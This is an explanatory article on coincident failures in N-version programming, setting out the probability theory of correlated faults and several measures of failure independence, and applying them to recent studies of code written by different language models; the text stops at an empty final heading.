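# Coincident bugs and vulnerabilities in code written by different language models

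## Bugs, failures and the idea of running several versions

A coincident failure occurs when two or more programs, written by different authors to the same specification, fail on the same input. Software engineers have studied such failures since the 1970s, chiefly because of N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs side by side and acts on the answer most of them give. This protects a system only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs. For decades people wrote these programs, but language models now write code too, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers began to measure whether programs from different models fail together and whether they contain the same security weaknesses.

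### Faults and failures

A specification states what a program must do, and a version is one complete program that a person or model writes to meet it. A fault, or bug, is a mistake in the code. A failure is a wrong result that a fault causes on a particular input.

Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 are not, unless they are also divisible by 400. Suppose a programmer writes a leap-year program that tests only for divisibility by 4. The fault is always present, but the program gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. It fails on 1900 and 2100. Over the calendar's full 400-year cycle it is wrong three times, so if every year were equally likely to come up, its probability of failure on demand (PFD), meaning the share of inputs on which it fails, would be 3 in 400. In a hotel's booking system, the same code has a PFD of zero for now, because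 nobody is booking rooms for 2100 yet. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make the general point in *Modelling software design diversity*, a survey of the probability theory, that a program's reliability can be defined only for a particular environment. A program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, so the uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive.

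Faults that look serious can cause surprisingly few failures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported on 27 student versions of a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. One version called a function that examines three points and passed it the height of point i instead of the height of point j. This mistake caused 1,297 failures in a million random tests. The version had already passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. A program that fails about 1.3 times in a thousand has roughly a three-in-four chance of passing such a test.

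Experiments of this kind need an oracle, the testers' term for whatever determines which results are wrong. It is usually another program. Knight and Leveson used a twenty-eighth version, their "gold program", which had already run on several million test cases in an earlier study. An oracle can also have faults. If it shares a fault with the versions under test, the experimenter misses the resulting failures. If it has a fault that the versions lack, every correct version appears to fail at once, and the experimenter wrongly records a coincident failure.

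### Failing together

Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, give the usual definition of a coincident failure as two or more versions failing on the same input. The wrong outputs need not match. A shared fault, which is the same mistake of logic in two or more versions, can occur without a coincident failure, and vice versa.

Different faults can cause the same failures, as the leap-year example shows. A colleague codes the calendar's full rule but passes it only the last two digits of the year. The years 1900, 2000 and 2100 all become 0, which is divisible by 400, so this program, like the first, wrongly calls 1900 and 2100 leap years and is right about 2000. The two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, although the first author forgot part of the rule and the second dropped two digits of the year.

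The same thing happens in larger programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures of the missile programs back to the code. They found that some apparently different logic errors produced correlated failures, because certain special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a NASA experiment with guidance software in which two dissimilar faults were in the module that detects broken sensors. Both tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed, so they produced bursts of failures together.

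Versions that share a fault can still rarely fail on the same input. Four of Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding sometimes makes their results differ. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on only eight of the million inputs. Counting shared faults in the code may therefore give a quite different figure from running the versions and counting coincident failures. Coincident failures are what matter to the operator of a system that relies on several versions, but anyone who hopes to prevent them also needs to know the faults.

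### A vote among programs

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978 as a software counterpart to a technique that hardware engineers already used. If a component may break, an engineer can install three and have a voting circuit pass on any output that at least two of them share. Running three copies of a program does not give the same protection, because every copy has the same faults and fails on the same inputs. In N-version programming, N teams instead write the program separately from the same specification, without contact. The finished system runs all N versions on every input and a voter selects the majority output, so a system with three versions still gives the correct output when only one is wrong.

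The outputs of two correct programs can differ in the last decimal place because the programs perform their calculations in a different order, and a voter that compares outputs strictly would count that as a disagreement. After this problem arose in an earlier study, Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision.

Some systems need only two versions. Littlewood and colleagues' standard example is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Two versions run on separate computers with separate sensors, and either can order the shutdown. This is a 1-out-of-2 system, and it fails only when both versions miss the same emergency. (One mistaken version can still shut the reactor down unnecessarily, which is expensive but safe.) Other designs compare two versions and switch to a safe state when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two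 programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a delay and left the crew to use backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed. Such designs need a safe state to switch to, so a system that has to keep running needs a third version to break the tie.

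### The arithmetic that made it attractive

Let each version fail on a share *p* of inputs, and suppose that the failures are independent: one version's failure on a random input does not change the probability that another fails on it. Both members of a 1-out-of-2 system then fail together on a share *p*² of inputs. A vote among three goes wrong when exactly two versions fail, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

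3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 1/1,000, this comes to 0.000002998. If three programs each failed on one input in 1,000, the majority vote would be wrong about 3 times in a million, over 300 times less often than any one program. With five versions, at least three would have to fail for the vote to be wrong, and the figure falls to about 1 in 100 million.

The formula counts any two failures as a failure of the whole system. That is right when the output is yes or no, since, as Kim and colleagues point out, all wrong answers are then identical. When the output is a number, two wrong versions may well produce different numbers, leaving no majority, and the voter can at least raise an alarm. The formula also assumes fairly good programs. If each version fails on more than half of its inputs, voting makes failure more likely.

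Independence would also have reduced the testing needed, which may have been the more important benefit for safety engineers. According to Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure. Showing that it fails no more than once in 10,000 takes about 46,000, a test that the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B reactor completed. Once in a million would take about 4.6 million. If failures were independent, an engineer could instead test two versions to the 1-in-1,000 level and multiply the two probabilities to get one in a million. Knight and Leveson cite enthusiasts who argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and even that a buyer could get the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

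All of this assumes that the versions fail independently. The table below shows what happens to the same versions, each failing on 1,000 inputs in a million, when some of those inputs make every version fail.

| System failures per million inputs | Failures independent | One tenth of each version's failures common to all | All failures common |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
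| 1-out-of-2 system | 1 | 101 | 1,000 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 102 | 1,000 |

If the versions share one failure in ten, a vote among three is still about ten times better than a single version, but about 34 times worse than it would be if the versions failed independently. Adding more versions would hardly help, because the 100 common failures would remain. Theory published in the 1980s implies that even programmers who never communicate should expect some overlap in their failures, and Knight and Leveson found it in their students' programs.

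### Cost, and the return of the question

N-version programming stayed rare partly because of doubts about independence and partly because of cost. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a June 2026 post on the Shape of Code blog, says that one version is expensive and N versions cost around N times as much. Littlewood and colleagues break the cost down further. Coding costs multiply directly. The specification is written only once, but it has to be unusually free of ambiguity, or correct versions will disagree. Someone must also design the voter and coordinate the teams. Testing may become cheaper, because engineers can run the versions against each other and investigate disagreements, but this misses any mistake on which all the versions agree.

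Few industries thought running several versions worthwhile. Railway signalling, reactor protection and Airbus flight controls adopted the method, though Airbus did not rely on it to have its A320, A330 and A340 families certified as airworthy. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

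Language models have reduced the work needed to produce several versions of a program. A language model is a statistical system trained on vast amounts of text, including public source code, to predict what comes next, and it can produce a program from a written specification. A coding agent is a language model together with a harness, the surrounding software that lets it edit files, run code and correct its own errors. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples of harnesses. Knight and Leveson's students logged an average of about 48 hours per program for reading, design and debugging. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. They consider the old question open again because many versions are now easy to get, and nobody can assume that they differ in ways that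 matter.

Generated code also raises the problem of vulnerabilities, which the pioneers of N-version programming hardly discussed. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or run commands on someone else's computer. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list, sorts such faults by kind. CWE-89, for example, is the mistake of pasting a visitor's text straight into a database command, so that a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Failure rates on random inputs are a poor measure of security because attackers choose their inputs. A weakness that shows on one input in a billion barely affects the PFD, but an attacker needs only that one input, and if most of the versions share the weakness, that input can defeat the vote as well. If several models tend to write the same weakness, a single attack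 may also work against separate programs used by many unconnected organisations.

We need to find out whether different language models make the same mistakes when they write the same program, and whether they do so more or less often than people did. Heavy overlap between models would not be surprising, because their makers train them on much of the same text and some models are derived from others. But people also learn from the same textbooks, and Knight and Leveson suspected before they ran any tests that programmers working independently would make mistakes on the same boundary cases. Comparing raw counts of coincident failures is not enough, because versions that fail often will often fail together by chance.

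## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* and showed that versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely for any real program.

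### From difficulty to joint failure

The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of programs that fail on input x, out of all the programs that a population of programmers might write to one specification. If θ(x) = 0.1, one program in ten gets x wrong, so a program picked at random has a 10% chance of failing on x. The chance comes only from not knowing which program we will get, because any one program's result on x is fixed.

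Eckhardt and Lee assume that each version is drawn at random from the population, independently of the others.

1. A random version fails on input x with probability θ(x). The average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each one arises and written E[θ], is the mean PFD of a single version.
2. Two separately drawn versions both fail on input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
3. The average of θ(x)² over all inputs, E[θ²], is the probability that a 1-out-of-2 system fails.

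The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². So

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the versions failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when θ is the same for every input that can arise. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low θ does not make failures independent if θ still varies between inputs.

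Suppose that 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. The mean PFD is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If their failures were independent, this probability would be 0.001², or 1 in a million, which is 100 times lower. When one version fails, the input must be among the difficult 1%, so the chance that the other version fails on it rises from 0.001 to 0.1. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of flight-control software, whose designers find it harder to program a correct response to a landing in severe wind shear than to level flight in perfect conditions.

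Joint failure rates can differ widely even when the mean PFD is the same. In every row of the table below, a single version fails on 1,000 inputs in a million.

| Where the difficulty lies | 1-out-of-2 system, failures per million | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.001 on every input | 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs | 100 | 280 | 86 |
| θ = 0.5 on 0.2% of inputs | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
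| θ = 0.8 on 0.125% of inputs | 800 | 1,120 | 1,178 |

When only one program in ten fails on a difficult input, extra versions still help, but far less than they would if the programs failed independently. When most programs fail on an input, the majority is usually wrong, and adding versions makes it wrong more often. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting is on average no worse than using one version if no input has a difficulty above one half. They had no data to estimate θ, so they made up a plausible example in which about 1% of inputs had any difficulty and none exceeded 0.1. In that example, it took 17 versions to get the system's failure probability below 1 in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

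A safety engineer who assumes that versions fail independently can misjudge the chance of a system failure by a very large factor. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions that vote once a second for an hour, each failing once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure during the hour is about 1 in 100 million. If we know only how often each version fails, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

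### Two populations with different difficulties

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all versions come from one population of programs. A project manager might use forced diversity, for example by requiring one team to write in C and the other in Java, or by giving the teams different testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each way of working, which they call a methodology, produces its own population of programs and so has its own difficulty function.

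Call the two functions θ_A and θ_B. On a given input x, a version from population A and a separately drawn version from population B both fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance of the two difficulty functions replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It is positive if inputs that are difficult for A tend to be difficult for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the two functions are identical, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

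Suppose that 1% of inputs involve awkward dates and another 1% involve awkward rounding. A's programs fail with probability 0.1 on the date inputs and never on any others, while B's do the same on the rounding inputs. Both populations have a mean PFD of 0.001. Two versions from A fail together on 100 inputs in a million, and so do two from B, but a version from A and a version from B never fail together. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on one input in a million, so the covariance is minus one in a million.

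A little overlap is enough to lose this advantage. Suppose A's programs fail on the date inputs with probability 0.09 and on the rounding inputs with probability 0.01, and B's do the reverse. The mean PFD is still 0.001, but two versions from A now fail together on 82 inputs in a million, and a mixed pair on 18. The mixed pair's rate is much lower, but it is still 18 times the rate expected under independence. Although A's and B's programs fail most often on different inputs, neither fails on the other 98% of inputs, which makes the covariance between their failure probabilities positive.

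Forced diversity can improve on a single population much more easily than it can do better than independence. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the average of θ_A θ_B cannot exceed the average of (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2. A mixed pair therefore fails no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. If we have no reason to prefer AA to BB, we should build AB, a rule that Littlewood also derives for hardware components. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that two versions from A may be better if B's programs are much less reliable than A's.

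The rule does not carry over to majority voting. For example, with three equally rare inputs and three methodologies, programs from the first methodology might always fail on inputs 1 and 2, programs from the second on 2 and 3, and programs from the third on 1 and 3. A vote among three programs from the same methodology then fails on two of the inputs. If we take one program from each methodology, two of the three are wrong on each of these inputs, so the vote fails on all three inputs.

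There is some evidence that failures can be negatively correlated. Bishop describes modified versions of nuclear reactor protection programs in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some faults in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while faults in a similar function of the other program could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so these faults could never make both programs fail on the same input. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

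### Correlation without copying

"Independent" has several meanings in discussions of N-version programming. Programmers develop their versions independently if they do not communicate or influence each other. The versions are independent given the input if, for any fixed input x, learning that one fails on x does not change the probability that another does. Failure independence, which voting calculations require, is the same condition when the input is not yet known. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, independent development makes failures independent for each fixed input, but they are still correlated across inputs. Butler and Finelli likewise warn that "independent programming" does not mean the same as "independent manifestation of errors".

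A correlation over inputs therefore doesn't prove that anyone copied. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1, a pair of versions fails together on 100 inputs in a million if nobody copies. If the second program is a copy of the first in one pair out of ten, those pairs fail together on 1,000 inputs in a million, which raises the average over all pairs to 190. Both figures are far above the single joint failure expected under independence, so a comparison with independence would not reveal the copying. An investigator would have to know how difficult each input is, usually from seeing how many other versions fail on it, and then check whether certain pairs fail together more often than that difficulty explains.

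Inputs can also be difficult in this sense without confusing anybody. Bishop describes an effect called error masking. Suppose that a program must raise an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If a fault makes the program treat one false condition as true, the alarm is still correct whenever another condition is true, so the program fails only when all the conditions are false. If they are all false on a tenth of inputs, two versions with unrelated faults of this kind fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if the mistakes inside the programs occur independently. Knight and Leveson's missile specification contains many such combinations of conditions, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for this effect.

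Unequal difficulty and common origin can, however, both describe the same cause. If every programmer in a population learned from a textbook with a mistake about leap years, most of their programs will fail on certain dates. In the theory, this appears as a high θ on those dates, just as it would if the calendar's rules were hard to program. Programmers who had used another textbook would form a population with a different difficulty function. Whether we describe the textbook's influence as difficulty or as common origin depends on which programmers we include in the population.

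Both theories describe averages over all possible pairs of programs. Two particular programs may fail together often or never, whether or not difficulty varies across inputs for their population. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with coin tossing, where two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased. For two finished programs, the probability of joint failure is the product of their PFDs plus the covariance of their failures over inputs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the owner of a two-version system has to measure how much the failures overlap, because it cannot be calculated from the theory.

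### What counts as a population of language models

When the programmers are human, most programs in the population are never written. Littlewood and colleagues considered θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, practically impossible to estimate for a new project, because estimating it would take many separately written programs. With language models, researchers can generate as many programs as they can pay for, but they have to decide which programs belong to the population.

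The simplest choice is to give one language model the same prompt repeatedly, in separate conversations. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions better than any group of people does. The draws are independent because nothing passes from one conversation to the next, and researchers can estimate θ(x) as precisely as they like by generating more programs. But the programs all come from the same model, so if it often makes a certain mistake, θ is high on the inputs where that mistake causes a failure. How much the programs vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. In the extreme case where the model writes the same program every time, θ is either 0 or 1 on each input, so E[θ²] equals E[θ] and a second version adds no protection against failure.

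A population can also be a mixture of programs from several language models. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied both theories to programs from 14 language models in four programming languages. They requested 100 programs for each combination of model, language and temperature. With five temperatures, this gave up to 2,000 programs per model, but only 400 for commercial models that do not let users set the temperature. Their calculations treat all programs as equally likely, so if all the programs were pooled, a model with 2,000 would have five times the weight of one with 400, regardless of how often people use each model.

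The probability that two programs fail together also depends on how researchers draw the pair from a mixture. Suppose half the programs come from each of two language models, and on a certain input 20% of the first model's programs fail and none of the second's do. The mixture's difficulty on that input is 0.1, so two programs drawn at random from the whole pool both fail with probability 0.01. If both programs come from the first model, the probability is 0.04. If they come from different models, it is zero. The figure for the whole pool is therefore too high for someone who plans to use one program from each model and too low for someone who plans to sample the first model twice.

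A language model restricted to one programming language corresponds to one of Littlewood and Miller's methodologies. The same model writing in C and in Java therefore produces two populations of programs, each with its own difficulty function. Almeida and colleagues pair programs from two such populations, which they call heterogeneous pairs, and also pair human-written programs with model-written ones. The formula applies to all of these pairs, but changing the language does not necessarily change the inputs on which the programs fail. A model that misunderstands the specification may well make the same mistake in both languages.

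Common training makes coincident failures harder to explain. Once we have fixed two language models and their prompts, their programs are independent given the input, even if the companies trained both models on the same text or derived one from the other. Any effect of the common training is in the two difficulty functions, and it adds to their covariance. Suppose that both models have a difficulty of 0.1 on the same 1% of inputs. Those inputs may be hard for anyone, or both models may have learned from the same faulty example. Their programs fail together on 100 inputs in a million in either case, so we can't tell from this rate which explanation is right. We would need other evidence, such as how people do on the same inputs, whether the wrong answers match, or whether closely related models overlap more than unrelated ones.

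To draw conclusions about language models in general, researchers have to assume that the models they tested were drawn independently and at random from a wider population. That is doubtful, because they choose models for price, fame or availability, and a few companies make several of them. Fourteen related models may vary much less than fourteen drawn at random.

Testing can also make programs more alike, because several coding agents may repair their programs with the same tests. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how conventional debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If every agent fixes the failures that the tests reveal, the remaining failures are on inputs that the tests missed, which are the same for every agent.

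Like the PFD of a single program, the probability of joint failure depends on how often each input occurs. Almeida and colleagues treat all their test inputs as equally likely, which is convenient but may not match real use. If the difficult inputs in the earlier example made up 2% of the total instead of 1%, joint failures would double to 200 in a million. The rate predicted by independence would rise from one in a million to four in a million, so the programs would fail together 50 times as often as independence predicts, instead of 100 times.

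## Measuring whether programs fail together

Versions sometimes fail together by chance, so researchers have to compare the number of coincident failures with the number expected if the versions failed independently. The studies of human-written and machine-written code use five measures for this, and the same test results can look alarming on one measure and harmless on another.

The raw data are always a failure vector for each version, which lists the version's passes and failures on a shared set of inputs. To produce these vectors, the researcher runs every version on those inputs and compares the results with the oracle's.

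### Coincidences in a whole set of versions

Knight and Leveson counted *K*, the number of test inputs on which at least two of their versions failed, and compared it with the number to expect if failures were independent. Let *n* be the number of inputs and *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*_N the shares of inputs on which the N versions fail. The probabilities that no version, exactly one version, and more than one version fails on an input are then

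P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_N)

P₁ = P₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*_N/(1 − *p*_N)]

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

The expected number of coincidences is *n*P_more, and

z = (*K* − *n*P_more) / √(*n*P_more(1 − P_more))

The denominator is the standard deviation of *K*, which measures how much *K* would vary by chance. If the programs failed independently, z would exceed 2.33 only about once in 100 experiments, and Knight and Leveson used that value as their threshold. The expected number is calculated from the programs' own failure rates, so frequent failures alone do not produce a high z.

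A high z shows that the excess over chance is real, but not how large it is. Suppose that two versions each fail on 1,000 of a million inputs, and on 100 of those together. The expected number of joint failures is 1, the standard deviation is also 1, and z is 99. If we test the same programs on ten million inputs, we should see about 1,000 joint failures where chance predicts 10, and z rises to 313. Because z grows with the square root of the number of inputs, we can't compare its values between experiments of different sizes. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 100 in both tests, so it is more suitable for such comparisons.

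z also depends on which versions are in the set. Ron and colleagues calculated a z of 29 for all 48 of their agent-written versions, but 81 for the Python versions alone, 187 for Rust and 253 for Pascal. *K* was nearly the same each time (429 for the whole set and 419 for each language), while the number expected by chance was much lower in the smaller sets. One poor version accounts for most of the chance coincidences in the whole set. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so it should coincide by luck with some other version's failure on about 85 of them, out of 115 coincidences expected in total. Without this one program, z for the remaining 47 would be about 70. Adding a bad program whose failures are mostly its own can therefore make a set of versions look more independent. Adding perfect programs has no effect on z at all.

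*K* counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or twenty. The number of failures matters to a voting system, because two failures among 27 versions will rarely spoil a vote among three of them, while twenty usually will.

The formula assumes that each version is equally likely to fail on every input. Knight and Leveson defend this assumption by saying that they drew the inputs at random and knew of no faults beforehand. The assumption is reasonable if we only want to know whether the versions will fail together in use. But the result doesn't show that the programmers had anything in common, because some inputs being harder than others could by itself produce the z of 99 above.

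### Two versions at a time

To find out which versions fail together, researchers compare failure vectors in pairs. Let *T* be the number of test inputs, *F*₁ and *F*₂ the numbers of failures of the two versions, and *O* the number of inputs on which both fail. Ron and colleagues use φ, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to passes and failures:

φ = (*TO* − *F*₁*F*₂) / √(*F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂))

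This measure is 1 if the versions fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as they would by chance. Unlike z, it does not grow with the number of inputs.

Reliable programs can have a small φ and still fail together much more often than chance predicts. The two versions that fail together 100 times as often as chance predicts have a φ of only 0.1. If both versions have the same PFD, *p*, they fail together with probability *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.001 and φ = 0.1, the first term contributes one joint failure per million inputs and the second contributes about 100.

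φ also understates the connection between versions that fail at different rates. Two of Knight and Leveson's programmers forgot the same case in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. On these failures alone, φ is 0.4, because it can reach 1 only when both versions fail equally often. At the negative end it has almost no room. Two versions that each fail on 1,000 inputs in a million and never together have a φ of −0.001.

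If a version never fails, φ is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. This happened in 615 of the 761 pairs that Ron and colleagues formed from programs in different languages. Another 81 pairs had a φ of exactly 1, which is 55% of the 146 pairs with a defined φ but only 11% of all 761.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had only about 30 tests for each programming problem, so they use a score that allows for the luck involved in a small suite. They suppose that each version keeps its number of failures but that these fall on tests at random. The overlap *O* then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, such as the number of aces in a hand of cards. It has the mean and variance

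E = *F*₁*F*₂/*T*

Var = *F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1))

and the score is Z = (*O* − E)/√Var.

Suppose one program fails 6 of 30 tests, another fails 5, and both fail 4 of the same tests. The expected overlap is 6 × 5/30 = 1. The variance is 6 × 5 × 24 × 25/(900 × 29), or about 0.69, so the standard deviation is 0.83 and Z is (4 − 1)/0.83, or about 3.6. Z is positive when the programs share more failures than expected by chance and negative when they share fewer. As with the Knight–Leveson z, failing many tests does not by itself produce a high Z.

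Z equals φ multiplied by √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests, so it too grows with more tests. Nogueira and colleagues use ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of 20.6 edge-case tests, which contain boundary values and unusual structures. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests have a Z of 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on twenty or twenty-one. A higher average Z for edge cases may therefore partly reflect the larger number of tests.

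In small suites, high scores also occur by chance more often than the normal distribution predicts. If two programs each fail one test in a suite of ten, Z is 3 if they fail the same test and −0.33 if they don't. The normal distribution gives a score of 3 or more a probability of about 1 in 740, but these programs would fail the same test by chance one time in ten. In the example with 30 tests, the exact probability of an overlap of at least four is about 1 in 390, whereas the normal distribution gives 1 in 6,600.

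Differences in difficulty between tests also raise Z. If only ten of the 30 tests ever cause a failure, and two unrelated programs each fail five of those ten at random, they will have 2.5 failures in common on average. The formula predicts 0.83, so the average Z is about 2.2. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge the problem and analyse ordinary and edge-case tests separately to reduce it, though difficulty can still vary within each group. They generated 900 programs for each problem, which should have been enough to estimate each test's difficulty and calculate the expected overlap from those estimates.

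### How much of the possible gain a vote delivers

Nogueira and colleagues use a measure called redundancy effectiveness to show how much a vote would help, which an operator cannot learn from a correlation. They take three or five programs for the same problem and count the group as correct only if a majority passes every test. The group's gain is its score, 1 if correct and 0 if not, minus the share of its members that pass every test alone. They also calculate the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Redundancy effectiveness is the total actual gain across many groups divided by the total possible gain.

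If three versions each fail one of ten tests and their failures are independent, the probability that at least two pass a given test is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The probability that the majority passes all ten is 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. No single version passes every test, so the possible gain from voting is 0.75. If the vote passes every test in 30% of such groups, the effectiveness is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4.

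Dividing by the possible gain adjusts for the quality of the programs. Three excellent programs may score well in a vote but gain almost nothing from it, while three weak ones may gain a lot and still score badly. However, the measure compares the vote with the average program in the group, so a vote can have high effectiveness and still be worse than the best single program. Scoring is also all or nothing, so a vote that cuts the failed tests from six to one counts as no gain.

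The benchmark is slightly inaccurate because it treats every test as an independent trial, although it takes each version's number of failures as known. If three versions each fail exactly two tests in ten, the formula gives a possible gain of 0.33. If those failures are distributed at random, the vote passes all ten tests only when no two versions fail the same one, which has probability (28/45) × (15/45), or 0.21. Unrelated failures would thus produce an effectiveness of about 0.62 instead of the intended 1. With one failure per version, it would be 0.96. This approximation can cause some of the shortfall from 1, especially among weak programs, and unequal difficulty adds to it.

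### The improvement ratio

For 1-out-of-2 systems, Almeida and colleagues use the ratio

R = PFD_A / PFD_AB

where PFD_A is the average PFD of a single program and PFD_AB that of a pair. If R is 10, a pair fails a tenth as often as one program. Under independence PFD_AB is PFD_A², so R is 1/PFD_A. If both programs always fail together, R is 1.

R measures how useful the second program is, but it must be compared with 1/PFD_A to tell us anything about correlation. In every row of the table below, the two versions share a tenth of their failures, so R is 10.

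| Inputs tested | Failures of each version | Joint failures | Expected by chance | z | φ | R | R under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 31 | 0.10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 0.09 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The versions in the last row fail independently, and those in the first two rows fall short of independence by a factor of 100. More reliable programs usually have a higher R simply because there is more room for improvement.

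Researchers usually plot R against PFD, starting with a large pool of programs and discarding the least reliable ones step by step to lower the pool's average PFD. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) applied this method to human-written programs from a contest website and concluded that unreliable programs fail almost independently. The scale of the graph partly explains this conclusion. At a PFD of 0.5, R would be 2 if programs failed independently and 1 if they failed identically, so even identical failures would appear close to the line for independence.

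At the reliable end of the graph, R can equal the number of programs in the pool. Suppose that a pool contains 999 perfect programs and one that fails on a share *q* of inputs. The average PFD is *q*/1,000. A randomly drawn pair can fail only if the faulty program is drawn both times, which has a probability of one in a million, so PFD_AB is *q*/1,000,000 and R is 1,000, whatever the fault is. Adding another thousand perfect programs would raise R to 2,000. If the two programs had to be different, no pair would ever fail and R would be infinite.

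Some of Almeida and colleagues' highest ratios follow this pattern. For the problem Factors and Factorials, they report an R of 1,206 from a pool with 1,205 perfect model-written programs, and an R of 897 for human programs in C, of which 896 were perfect. They advise caution at these extremes because a single remaining fault may dominate the pool. They also call "deceptive" a ratio of over 2.9 million that came from pairing human programs with those of open-weight models, at a PFD where independence would give a ratio of 100,000.

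### One fault, many failures

Knight and Leveson's 27 versions failed about 19,000 times in total, all because of 45 faults. If two programs contain the same mistake and it makes both fail on the same 1,000 of a million inputs, z is 999. This is good evidence that the two programs fail together, but it is only one observation of two programmers making the same mistake. Testing more inputs would give a more precise measure of the overlap but would not show whether the next two programmers would do the same.

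For claims about programmers or language models in general, the sample size is closer to the number of separately made mistakes, and the number of different problems matters too. Knight and Leveson say their result is conditional on the one application they used. Counting pairs of programs also exaggerates the evidence. The 900 programs that Nogueira and colleagues requested for a problem can form about 400,000 pairs, but each program belongs to 899 of them, and one model's habitual mistake may appear in thousands. A simple safeguard is to recalculate the result with one fault, model or problem left out at a time.

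### Acceptance tests, chosen problems and oracles

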